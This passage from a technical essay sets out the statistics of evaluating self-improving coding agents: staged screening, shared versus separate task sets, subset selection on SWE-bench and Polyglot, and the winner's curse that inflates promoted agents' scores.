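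Some searches have no fixed pass mark and accept any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, the agent it would replace. If both have a true success rate of 40% and are tested on separate sets of 60 tasks, the candidate scores higher 46% of the time, so the rule accepts nearly half of all changes that make no difference. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule in searches that repeatedly edited the prompts small language models used to solve school maths and science problems. When no large improvement was available, each run accepted 13 to 21 changes on average, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on a larger separate test. These were prompt edits judged on small sets of questions (40 in the maths experiment), so the exact figures won't carry over to coding agents. The same remedy still applies, which is to require a margin over the incumbent, at least at the stage where a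 candidate replaces it.

### Errors over several stages

A good agent has to pass every stage, so each added stage raises the chance of rejecting it. If three independent tests each reject 5% of good agents, only 86% (0.95³) pass all three.

That multiplication is correct only if each stage uses new tasks and ignores earlier results. In most of these searches the stages are nested, so the first ten results count towards the score on 60, and those 60 count towards the score on 200. An agent that was lucky at the start therefore keeps that advantage in later stages. If the pass mark at the second stage is 27 out of 60, an agent that solved seven of its first ten tasks needs to solve 20 of the next 50, while one that solved two needs 25. If both have a true solve rate of 50%, the first has a 94% chance of passing and the second has a 56% chance.

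The formula that Qin and colleagues give for two-stage trials handles this by going through the possible first-stage results one at a time. For a first mark of a out of n₁ and a second mark of b out of n₁ + n₂, the chance of passing both is the sum, over every k from a to n₁, of

(chance of k successes in n₁) × (chance of at least b − k successes in n₂)

Nesting saves task runs. It also lets more good agents through than multiplying the stages' pass probabilities would suggest, because agents that pass one stage have a head start at the next. Weak agents that were lucky early also benefit, so promoted agents' scores tend to be too high. A later section discusses this bias.

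### How small a difference a test can detect

More tasks make smaller differences visible, but the number needed rises quickly. Suppose that agents A and B take separate random sets of n tasks each. The usual standard is to call a difference real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and to want an 80% chance of meeting that condition when the difference exists. This 80% is the test's power. For separate samples and one attempt per task, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

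n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / δ²

where δ is the true difference, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% condition and 0.84 to the 80% power. For agents at 40% and 45%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

Each agent needs that many tasks of its own, so the comparison takes over 3,000, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Testing each agent on a separate half of the benchmark, 250 tasks each, could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points. With 60 tasks per agent, the difference would have to be about 25 points.

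Leaving out the 0.84 makes a test look more sensitive than it is. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the measured scores of two models near 50% must differ by 11 points in a comparison of this kind to meet the 5% condition. If the true difference were 11 points, the measured difference would fall short about half the time.

Many improvements that researchers look for are smaller than this. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, collected 171 results from papers on self-improving agents and found that the new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size with separate samples would take about 3,300 tasks per agent.

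They also tested whether a search can identify its own good candidates. They generated 100 skills, which are written instructions for an agent, and ran each many times on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The skills did differ in quality, but a selection rule based on one attempt per task picked the better of two only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. This result is consistent with the top row of the first table, though it comes from one pool of skills on 11 tasks, and larger changes to a harness would be easier to identify.

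Much less testing is enough if the question concerns only one fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, two runs of all 500 tasks per agent can detect a five-point difference, while detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs. Testing both agents on the same tasks also reduces the number of tasks needed for more general conclusions. The size of the reduction depends on how similarly the agents behave, as the next section explains.

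### A three-stage design for 3,000 task runs

Suppose that a search has a budget of 3,000 task runs and an incumbent with a true rate of 40%, known accurately from earlier testing. It generates 50 candidates. Half are broken, as in the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Of the rest, 22 are no better than the incumbent and three have a true rate of 50%. The stages are nested:

- All candidates take 10 tasks and need 2 solutions to continue.
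- Those that pass take 50 more and need 27 solutions out of 60.
- Those that pass again take 140 more and need 90 solutions out of 200 to replace the incumbent.

The lenient first mark is there to remove broken agents. The other two are both 45%, halfway between the rates that the search needs to tell apart. The binomial formula gives these results:

| | 25 broken candidates | 22 candidates at 40% | 3 candidates at 50% |
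|---|---|---|---|
| Still in after 10 tasks | 0% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| Still in after 60 tasks | 0% | 25.1% | 81.2% |
| Accepted after 200 tasks | 0% | 5.6% | 78.3% |
| Average task runs each | 10 | 93 | 173 |

The first stage takes 500 task runs, the second about 1,200 and the third about 1,110, for an expected total of about 2,810. The budget is usually enough for nine promotions to the last stage, and the expected number is eight. In roughly one in four searches, more than nine candidates qualify, and the search must then leave out the lowest scorers or exceed the budget.

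A truly better agent passes all three stages 78% of the time, compared with the 75% given by multiplying the separate chances of passing each stage. Most of the losses occur at the 60-task stage, so its pass mark is the one to lower if more money becomes available. With a mark of 25 instead of 27, about 92% of the better agents would reach the last stage, but so would 44% of the ordinary ones, and the expected number of task runs would rise to about 3,450.

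The better agents need the most testing, because they usually take all 200 tasks. Mander and Thompson (2010), in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis*, make a related point about drug trials. A design that minimises the testing of useless drugs may require more testing than necessary when a drug works, so they look for designs that require little testing in that case. In an agent search, however, failures greatly outnumber successes and account for most of the testing, so it makes sense to design the stages mainly to reduce the time spent on failures.

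Spending the same budget on a single stage gives a worse result. The table assumes the same mix of candidates and a 45% mark throughout:

| Design | Candidates tested | Better agents accepted | Ordinary agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks for everyone | 50 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 200 tasks for everyone | 15 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Three stages | 50 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

If the search tests every candidate on 60 tasks, it finds slightly more of the better agents, but most of the agents it accepts are no improvement. With 200 tasks each, it makes fewer mistakes but tests so few candidates that often none of them will be better.

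The design depends heavily on the assumed ten-point gain. If the better candidates had a true rate of 45% instead, only 38% of them would survive. Lowering the final pass mark would keep more of them but would also pass more ordinary agents, because the standard error is 3.5 points even with 200 tasks.

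## Choosing the tasks for each stage

The sample sizes in the last section apply when each candidate gets its own random set of tasks. Most searches give all candidates the same tasks, which makes comparisons more precise without extra testing.

### Shared or separate tasks

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same n tasks. Write A = 1 for a task that agent A solves and A = 0 for one it fails, and likewise for B. The gap between their scores is the average of B − A over the tasks, and its variance is

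Var(score difference) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

Here σ_A² is p_A(1 − p_A), as before. Cov(A, B) is the covariance, the share of tasks that both agents solve minus the share they would both solve if their successes were unrelated (p_A × p_B). When the agents take separate random tasks, their results are independent, so the covariance term is zero.

The covariance is nearly always positive when agents share tasks, because some tasks are easier than others for every agent. It should be especially large for a parent and its child, which use the same model and most of the same code. Wang and Miller both say the gain in precision requires no extra testing, and they recommend paired comparison (on the same tasks) wherever possible.

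The variance is easier to calculate from the tasks on which the agents disagree, since the others add nothing to the gap. If they disagree on a share d of tasks and the true difference is δ, the variance per task is d − δ². For small differences δ² hardly matters, and the sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

If the agents from the earlier example, at 40% and 45%, disagree on a fifth of tasks (B alone solves 12.5% and A alone solves 7.5%), then testing both on the same tasks requires n ≈ 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 630 tasks, compared with 1,530 per agent for separate sets. If the search has stored the incumbent's results on those tasks, it only has to run the candidate.

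| Share of tasks on which the agents disagree | Tasks needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 30% | 940 |
| 49% (successes unrelated) | 1,540 |

Even 630 tasks is more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If two candidates get different results on 20% of tasks, a paired test using all 500 could reliably detect a difference of about 5.6 points. With 60 tasks, it could detect a difference of about 16 points, compared with 25 if each candidate were tested on a separate set.

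Disagreement much below 20% may be unrealistic, because an agent's results often differ between attempts at the same task. Repeat runs by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that their 34.4% agent gets a different result on about 22% of tasks on a second attempt, and their 63.5% agent on about 12%. A child whose edit makes no difference would get a different result from its parent about as often. Pairing removes the effect of which tasks were drawn, but not the random variation between attempts.

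For estimating one agent's true success rate, attempts at new tasks are more useful than repeated attempts at old ones. But if two agents find the same tasks easy and hard, which tasks are sampled has almost no effect on the difference between their success rates, so a second attempt at an old task helps the comparison nearly as much as an attempt at a new one.

A search compares more than two agents. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models, with a separate term for the difficulty of each question. In a test with six models on 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model was better than another were reliable only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. Accounting for the number of comparisons matters more in a search that tests 50 candidates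 against one incumbent, since a few harmless edits will look like improvements by chance.

Fu and colleagues object that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a search that draws tasks at random from the whole benchmark for each agent, lets some agents score well only because their tasks were easy. In SIFT, they give every agent the same 50 tasks. The figures for the 34.4% agent suggest that two identical copies of it would typically differ by 9.5 points on separate sets of 50 tasks and by 6.7 points on a shared set. So the objection is sound, but most of the error remains when agents share the same tasks.

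The drawback of a fixed set is that the search can adapt to it. Ren and colleagues raise this as a general concern about searches that keep selecting on the same tasks. A harness change that suits a few particular tasks helps every descendant that inherits it if the set is fixed, but only the agents that happen to draw those tasks if each agent gets separate random ones.

Fu and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench show that a gain on a fixed set of tasks can disappear on a larger one. The top scorer in their search solved 19 of the 50 search tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent. Over three runs of the full 89-task benchmark, it averaged 28.1% and the starting agent averaged 29.2%. The five extra tasks could easily be luck, so this is not clear evidence that the agent had adapted to the search tasks.

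A search could also draw a new set of tasks for each generation and give it to the parent and all the new candidates. The comparison is then paired, and no set stays in use long enough for the search to adapt to it. Retesting the parent doubles the testing if there is one candidate per parent, but adds only a tenth if there are ten.

### Representative or informative tasks

A representative set of tasks gives candidates about the same scores as the full benchmark would. An informative set is chosen to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. These aims conflict because a task that every candidate solves doesn't help rank them, but leaving out all such tasks makes the scores too low.

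*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to build a representative set of tasks, using benchmarks for agents that operate a desktop computer. It describes each task by the results that many earlier agents got on it, so two tasks count as similar if the same agents do well on both. A program starts with a set of tasks and swaps them one at a time, keeping swaps that bring the set's mix of results closer to the full benchmark's. It does this from 100 starting sets and keeps the closest match.

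To check the method, Aggarwal and colleagues left out one agent at a time, built the task set from the other agents' results, and compared the missing agent's score on that set with its score on the full benchmark. They chose the smallest set for which the rank correlation between the two kinds of score stayed at 0.95 or above (1 means an identical order). They needed only 50 of the 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, but 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld 2.0. No fixed fraction is therefore safe to use for every benchmark.

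*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) aims to rank agents instead, and keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This filter favors tasks with a high p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of solving a particular task. That quantity is largest at 50% and falls to zero for tasks that agents always or never solve. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the filter kept about 20 tasks, and the resulting rankings of 28 agents had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. Random sets of the same size averaged 0.90, but individual sets ranged from 0.70 to 0.98. Across the study's eight benchmarks, small sets predicted rankings much more reliably than they predicted scores.

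Those agents were easy to tell apart, however. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which supplied the SWE-bench results, reports scores from 0% to 54% on the 50 tasks. Candidates in a self-improvement search use the same model and often differ by only a few points.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* They ran 24 searches, each with 80 proposed harnesses, and tested every working candidate on all 300 search items. They then replayed the searches from the records, revealing all 300 results for each of the first ten candidates but only 60 for each later one. The candidates and the number of results stayed the same, so only the choice of items could affect the outcome.

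One measure was how often the limited results put close pairs in the right order, where a close pair is two candidates within three points of each other on all 300 items. Guessing would get half of them right. Luo and colleagues filled in the missing results with a statistical model, and the scores for the four ways of choosing items were:

| Items given to each later candidate | Close pairs ordered correctly |
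|---|---|
| Same informative items for all | 73.2% |
| Different selections of informative items | 67.4% |
| Same random items for all | 64.9% |
| Different random items | 62.6% |

Sharing items adds about two points when the items are random and nearly six when they are informative. In a random set, many of the 60 items are solved by every candidate or by none, and pairing doesn't help on those.

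The informativeness of an item depends on how evenly the candidates split on it. If a of the n candidates tested on an item got full credit, its solve rate p is treated as uncertain, with a Beta(a + 1, n − a + 1) distribution. The score is then

I = 4 × (mean of p(1 − p) − 2 × standard deviation of p(1 − p))

The factor of 4 makes the highest possible value 1, and the subtraction lowers the score of items with little evidence. After ten candidates, an item scores 0.73 if five of them solved it, 0.47 if seven did, and 0.03 if nine did.

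Using informative items creates a problem for the archive, because they leave out the easiest and hardest items, so scores on them can't be compared with scores on the full set. Suppose an early candidate always solves 140 of the 300 items, never solves 100, and solves half of the remaining 60. Its full score is 56.7%. A later candidate that solves 55% of those 60 and is otherwise identical would score 57.7% on the full set. But if the search tests it only on the 60, its recorded score is 55%, and it ranks below the weaker early candidate.

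Luo and colleagues put both scores on a common scale with a response model, which estimates each candidate's chance of solving each item from the item's difficulty and the candidate's strengths. They estimate the difficulties from the first ten candidates' results and then keep them fixed. For each later candidate, the model uses 60 observed results to estimate the candidate's strengths and predict the other 240 results. The candidate's score is the average of all 300 observed and predicted results.

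The response model reduced what the paper calls archive regret, the gap between the average full score of the ten best candidates so far and that of the ten the search ranks highest. Regret was 0.0043 with the response model and 0.0102 with raw averages, or about 0.4 and 1.0 points. Yet the two methods ranked candidates almost equally well overall, with rank correlations of 0.862 for the response model and 0.865 for raw averages. Raw averages increased regret mainly where the archive mixed fully tested candidates with partly tested ones.

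The 73.2% may be inflated because the 300-item scores used to check the order include the same 60 recorded results, along with any luck in them. Items with evenly split results account for more of that luck than others, so choosing those items would improve agreement with the recorded totals even if it did nothing to identify better agents. Luo and colleagues also ran new searches with their full method, EvalAlloc, and scored the chosen harnesses on separate test items. Replacing informative items with random ones lowered the average score from 70.8% to 67.9%. This result is better evidence, but it comes from three runs per benchmark, and the scores on one benchmark had a standard deviation of eight points.

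The benchmarks are also unlike SWE-bench. Two consist of questions about text, one involves judging whether claims are true, and one tests whether a model follows instructions. Coding tasks take many more steps, so luck probably affects each attempt more and 60 items would separate candidates less well. Sharing items should still help with coding tasks, since the advantage follows from the variance formula.

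In a long search, the informative tasks also change. If the starting agent solves 20% of tasks and the best descendant solves 50%, many tasks that no agent could solve at first will distinguish the later agents. A set chosen using the first ten candidates' results would contain few of these tasks. Ndzomga recommends reselecting the tasks after a large jump in ability, which would require running some agents on the full benchmark again.

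### The task lists in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues published the tasks for every stage of their search. The SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: Django (a web framework), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and Astropy (an astronomy library). The table compares the cumulative task counts at each stage with the breakdown of the full benchmark in *Pairing Matters*, a 2026 study of coding agents.

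| Project | First 10 | First 60 | All 200 | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 10 | 35 | 153 | 231 |
| Sphinx | 0 | 25 | 25 | 119, with SymPy |
| SymPy | 0 | 0 | 0 | (counted with Sphinx) |
| Astropy | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Eight other projects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |

Ten Django tasks are good enough for the opening check, since a broken agent will fail in any project.

The next 50 tasks are based on SWE-bench-verified-mini, a small version of the benchmark by Marius Hobbhahn. *SWE-Replay* (2026) says it needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB and has about the same distribution of agent performance, test pass rates and difficulty as the full set. It has 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks, which a random draw would almost never produce, although *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* calls it a random subset. Even if all 119 tasks in the combined count were from Sphinx, fewer than one draw in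 50 million would contain only those two projects. Hobbhahn probably considered only projects that take up little space, then looked for tasks whose results resembled those of the full benchmark.

This makes the 50 tasks representative in difficulty but not in content. Ren and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to test how well their agents' gains carry over to SWE-bench Verified, so their result of 73.3% also covers only two projects. Their 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro come from 11 projects.

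The last 140 tasks are 22 from Astropy followed by 118 from Django, in order of task number. Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken the next 140 unused tasks from an alphabetical list. As a result, Django makes up 77% of the 200 tasks but 46% of the full benchmark. A change that raised an agent's success rate by ten points only on Django tasks would add 7.7 points to its score on the 200 tasks but 4.6 on all 500.

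The changing mix also affects comparisons within the search. Suppose an agent solves half of the Django and Astropy tasks but only 30% of the Sphinx tasks. Sphinx's share falls from 42% of the first 60 tasks to 12.5% of the 200, so the agent's expected score rises from 41.7% to 47.5%. Promotion would therefore raise its weight as a parent from 0.30 to 0.44 without any change in the agent. Luo and colleagues solve the same problem with a response model, but here giving each project the same weight at every stage would be enough.

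Some evidence suggests that the 200 tasks are about as hard as the rest. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, scored 51.0% on them and 53.0% on the full benchmark, a difference that chance could easily explain. But one agent's scores are not enough to show that a harness tuned on mostly Django tasks would do as well on SymPy. The best agent's 50.0% therefore comes from three projects, with most of the tasks from Django. Its gain extends beyond Django, since the same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

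*Pairing Matters* uses a more varied selection of 100 SWE-bench tasks that deliberately favours the smaller projects, with only 33 tasks from Django and 42 from the eight projects that the table groups together. A plain average over these tasks does not estimate the full benchmark score either, but weighting each project's success rate by its share of the benchmark's 500 tasks does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's lists cannot be reweighted this way because they have no tasks from nine projects.

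The Polyglot lists are closer to random samples. The 50 tasks cover all six languages, with the fewest in C++ (four) and the most in Java (11). But several are the same exercise in different languages, and Wordy appears in four languages. The list has 38 distinct exercises, so it probably gives somewhat less information than 50 unrelated tasks would.

### Should larger sets contain the smaller ones?

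Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Their SWE-bench sets are nested, but their 50 Polyglot tasks are new except for Dominoes, a Python exercise that is also among the first ten. Results on the first ten do not count towards the score on the 50.

Nesting saves task runs and makes every comparison at least partly paired. If one agent has taken 60 tasks and another 200, the search can compare them on the 60 they share. If each stage uses new tasks instead, an agent that advances still shares the earlier stage's tasks with one that doesn't, but its main score comes from tasks the other never attempted.

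Nested scores keep the luck that helped an agent win promotion, which is the argument for using new tasks. When scores are used only to choose parents, a small bias may be acceptable in exchange for more data. The bias matters more for the agent whose score the researchers will publish.

A search can avoid the bias without extra task runs by leaving out the first 60 of a promoted agent's 200 tasks and using the score on the other 140. At a true rate of 50%, this raises the standard error from 3.5 to 4.2 points. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score would then cover only Django and Astropy, because all the Sphinx tasks are in the first 60. Giving each promoted agent 200 new tasks instead would take 60 more runs per promotion. Ten promotions would add 600 runs to the roughly 4,250 estimated earlier, an increase of 14%.

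Shuffling the benchmark once makes either choice easier. In the final selection step of EvalAlloc, Luo and colleagues put the items in one random order, the same for every candidate, and test on the first 30, then 60, 120 and all 300. Each set contains the previous one, and both the set as a whole and its newly added items are random samples of the benchmark. If SWE-bench Verified were shuffled this way, the first 60 tasks would include about 28 from Django on average, and the next 140 about 65. Limiting storage would be harder, since even the first 60 tasks would usually come from most of the 12 projects.

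## Why a promoted agent's score is too high

A search promotes an agent because it scored well, and a high score on a small test usually includes some luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new tasks, so promoted agents tend to score lower when retested. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. It appears when a search compares many scores and keeps the highest. The score of an agent picked in advance is about as likely to be too low as too high.

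### Forty equal agents

Suppose a search tests 40 agents on 60 tasks each, and all 40 have a true rate of 40%. Their scores will still differ, with a standard error of 6.3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of K scores lies on average κ_K standard errors above the true rate. The factor κ_K is about 1.0 for four agents, 1.5 for ten, 2.2 for 40 and 2.4 for 80. The best of the 40 will therefore score about

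40 + 2.16 × 6.3 ≈ 54%

The search seems to have gained 14 points, although no agent is better than any other. If the search promotes the winner and runs it on 140 more tasks, the winner solves about 56 of them. Adding the 32 it solved earlier gives 88 out of 200, or 44%. Only the 140 new tasks alone give the correct score, 40%.

A score of 44% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, but that figure doesn't account for how the agent was selected. It describes chance errors in both directions, whereas the chance error in a promoted agent's score on the first 60 tasks nearly always raises that score. Those tasks make up 30% of the 200, so 30% of that error carries into the final score. An ordinary confidence interval has the same flaw. According to *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), such intervals can be too optimistic for any option chosen because it measured best.

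The next table gives the average excess of the best score over the true rate, in points, for equal agents at 40%:

| Agents compared | 60 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 80 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

A longer search increases the bias only slightly. Doubling the number of agents from 40 to 80 adds less than two points to the bias when each agent is tested on 60 tasks, whereas testing 40 agents on 200 tasks instead of 60 reduces it by six points.

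These figures assume independent errors, but most searches give every agent the same tasks. If those tasks are easy, all 40 scores rise together, so only the rest of the error affects which agent comes first. Suppose that the same tasks are easy or hard for all the agents, and that luck in the attempts accounts for half of the variance, as it did for one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran repeatedly. The best of the 40 then averages 50% on the 60 tasks, 43% on the nested 200, and still 40% on new tasks. If the agents are equally good overall but good at different things, the best score on 60 tasks will be between 50% and 54%.

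The assumption that all the agents are equal is harder to defend, because a search is meant to find better ones. If some are better, part of the winner's lead is real.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. They consider a loop that produces several candidates from one incumbent, scores them all on the same items, and compares each with the incumbent. For candidate k,

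measured gain = true gain + c + η_k

All candidates share the error c because every comparison subtracts the same incumbent score. If the incumbent was unlucky on these items, every candidate looks better than it is. The other error, η_k, comes from candidate k's own luck.

Suppose the true gains vary from candidate to candidate with a standard deviation of s, and the individual errors with a standard deviation of e_η. The spread of the measured gains within one batch is then

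σ = √(s² + e_η²)

If all these quantities follow bell curves, the real share of a candidate's lead over the batch average is on average

h² = s² / (s² + e_η²)

Animal breeders use the same kind of ratio to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in their offspring. The best of K candidates leads the batch average by κ_K × σ, and a share h² of that is real, so the measured gain overstates the true gain by

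(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

plus the average of c, which is zero when the items are fresh.

Suppose the 40 agents' true rates now vary around 40% with a standard deviation of five points. All of the agents take the same tasks, and half of the variance is again due to luck in the attempts.

| Tasks | Winner's apparent lead | Real share | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6 points | 25% | 5.4 points | 16.2 points |
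| 60 | 14.5 points | 56% | 8.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 12.0 points | 81% | 9.7 points | 2.3 points |

Testing candidates on more tasks makes selection more accurate, so the promoted agent's real lead grows even though its apparent lead shrinks. A run with a smaller reported improvement may therefore have found the better agent.

The formula applies to the best candidate in each batch, whether or not the search accepts it. Accepting only candidates that beat the incumbent makes the bias worse when most changes do harm, because a harmful change has to score well by luck to be accepted. A single candidate that is truly one standard error worse than the incumbent scores higher about one time in six, and in those cases its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. If the two agents disagree on a fifth of 60 shared tasks, one standard error is 5.8 points. An accepted change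 that lowers the true score by 5.8 points would then appear, on average, to raise it by about three.

### Reusing one test set

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites per generation for 20 generations. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77), and school maths (GSM8K). Each loop used the same selection set throughout, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the Qwen model and the task.

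In their main study they planned the hypotheses and tests in advance and ran each setting eight times. The loops used greedy acceptance, which means keeping the best candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. The table gives the average true gain over the starting instruction and the final instruction's inflation, its selection score minus its held-out score, in points:

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
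|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, measured accuracy rose 12.5 points in the 16-item loops while true accuracy fell slightly. The larger set clearly led to better instructions only on TREC, and it required testing each candidate on sixteen times as many items.

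Inflation grows over a run. With 16 items, and after subtracting the starting instruction's own offset, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 after the tenth. For instructions accepted in the first generation, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0, although the prediction was off by as much as six points in individual settings. Later acceptances added 5.2 points of inflation, less than the 9.7 the model would predict for fresh items.

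The likely reason is that the loop has already selected its incumbent for luck on these same items. If the incumbent's score is ten points too high, a candidate that is truly five points better and has an accurate score appears five points worse, so the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they present it only as a possible mechanism because candidates may share some of the incumbent's luck. A coding agent would probably share part of it. A child has most of its parent's code and tends to do well on tasks that suited the parent, but it makes its own attempts at them, so it doesn't inherit the parent's lucky attempts.

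An incumbent's inflated score also blocks bad changes. In one exploratory setting on TREC, drawing a new selection set every generation raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33, but the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the set stayed the same. There were only three runs of each kind, too few to settle the matter, and the loops with new sets also had fewer usable candidates per generation. Still, the result is a reason for caution about drawing new tasks each generation. If most changes do harm and each test is small, new tasks give every bad change another chance to be accepted.

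Better measurement avoids this trade-off but requires more attempts per task. Zeng and colleagues ran a search for better skills with one attempt per validation task and again with 16. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored around 80% by luck and became the incumbent. No later candidate could beat it, so the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 attempts per task raised the mean final test score over 16 runs from 61.4% to 64.4%.

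The gap between recorded and true gains is widest when there is little left to gain. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. Over eight runs with 16 items, the recorded gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, is closer to an archive search because it keeps a pool of prompts and returns the top scorer. Hu and Tang started it from its own best prompt with 16 validation items, and by the end its pools held 114 programs on TREC and 80 on Banking77. GEPA recorded a gain of 25 points on each task, but the true gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. In cases where GEPA overstated the gain by a lot, the overstatement was up to 1.9 times what the formula predicts, perhaps because GEPA had already used the same items to decide what entered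 the pool.

A search can still do well with small tests. Starting from a one-sentence prompt on TREC, GEPA's true gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256, for the same total number of evaluations. Using 16 items left enough evaluations to build a pool of 91 programs, compared with nine when using 256. However, the 16-item search recorded a gain of 45 points, so its log was useless for judging how well it had done.

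### Skills and prompts on Terminal-Bench

In the experiment described earlier, Zeng and colleagues studied tasks closer to a coding agent's work. Comparing two skills on one attempt per task identified the better one 49.7% of the time. Using two attempts did no better, at 48.6%, and three ways of having a language model judge the attempts scored between 45% and 49%. About 30% of all the skills were worse than having no skill, compared with 62% of those the one-attempt rule accepted. The 62% figure is so uncertain that the rule may have been no worse than picking at random.

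A search can't make progress if every candidate is equally good, so Zeng and colleagues also checked whether some skills were better than others. They ran another 100 skills on ten tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The best skill averaged 57.5%, compared with 49.2% for the whole pool. That lead is weak evidence because the winner's curse applies here too. With 160 attempts each, the luckiest of 100 equal skills could easily score seven or more points above the average. Their other comparison allows for this. Choosing the best skill separately for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, compared with 58.4% for the same procedure on simulated pools of equal skills. The real differences are therefore worth about three points, which a single attempt per task is unlikely to detect.

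Zeng and colleagues' most direct test of the winner's curse used the records of finished searches. For each of two models, they collected eight runs of GEPA and eight of SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a skill one change at a time. Each search had tested every version once on each of 18 validation tasks. The researchers then reran all the versions on the same tasks, aiming for eight attempts per task. The searches had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, equivalent to less than two extra tasks out of 18. On re-evaluation, the average gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

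The experiment used the same 18 tasks both times, so an agent that had adapted to them would have kept its advantage the second time. Almost none of that advantage remained, so the recorded gains came mainly from lucky attempts.

These searches changed skills and prompts, and their selection rules used only one or two attempts per task. Changes to harness code can have much larger effects. In the same study, two methods that rewrite the harness raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, because the starting agent kept only its last two steps in memory. Even a noisy test will detect a gain that large. The Darwin Gödel Machine's early repairs to its crude file editor were probably changes of this kind, and its later refinements were probably more like the changes to skills.

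### The two drops on Polyglot

When Zhang and colleagues retested their best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, its score fell by about seven points. Fu and colleagues saw almost the same drop in a SIFT search with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the coding model.

| Search | Starting agent, 50 tasks | Best agent, 50 tasks | Starting agent, all 225 | Best agent, all 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% | 38.0% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
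| SIFT | 16% | 38% | 20.0% | 31.1% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps about two thirds of its gain when retested on the full benchmark. SIFT keeps only half, partly because its starting agent did worse on the 50 search tasks than on the full benchmark. Both retests include those 50 tasks. If SIFT's best agent solved the same 19 of them again, it solved 51 of the other 175, or 29.1%.

Luck alone could explain drops of this size. Among just ten agents with the same true success rate of 30%, the top scorer on 50 tasks would on average score seven to ten points too high, depending on how much of their error is shared. Adaptation to the tasks could also explain the drops. In both searches, the model that proposes changes reads logs of failed tasks, so some changes may help only on those tasks.

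Moving from 50 tasks to 225 changes both the tasks and the attempts, so either explanation could account for the lower score. Running the best agent several more times on the original 50 tasks would help separate them. An average of about 30% would mean the 38% came mostly from lucky attempts, while an average near 38% would mean the agent is better at those 50 tasks than at the rest. The second result still wouldn't prove that the search had tailored its changes to those tasks, because selection also favours agents that happen to suit them.

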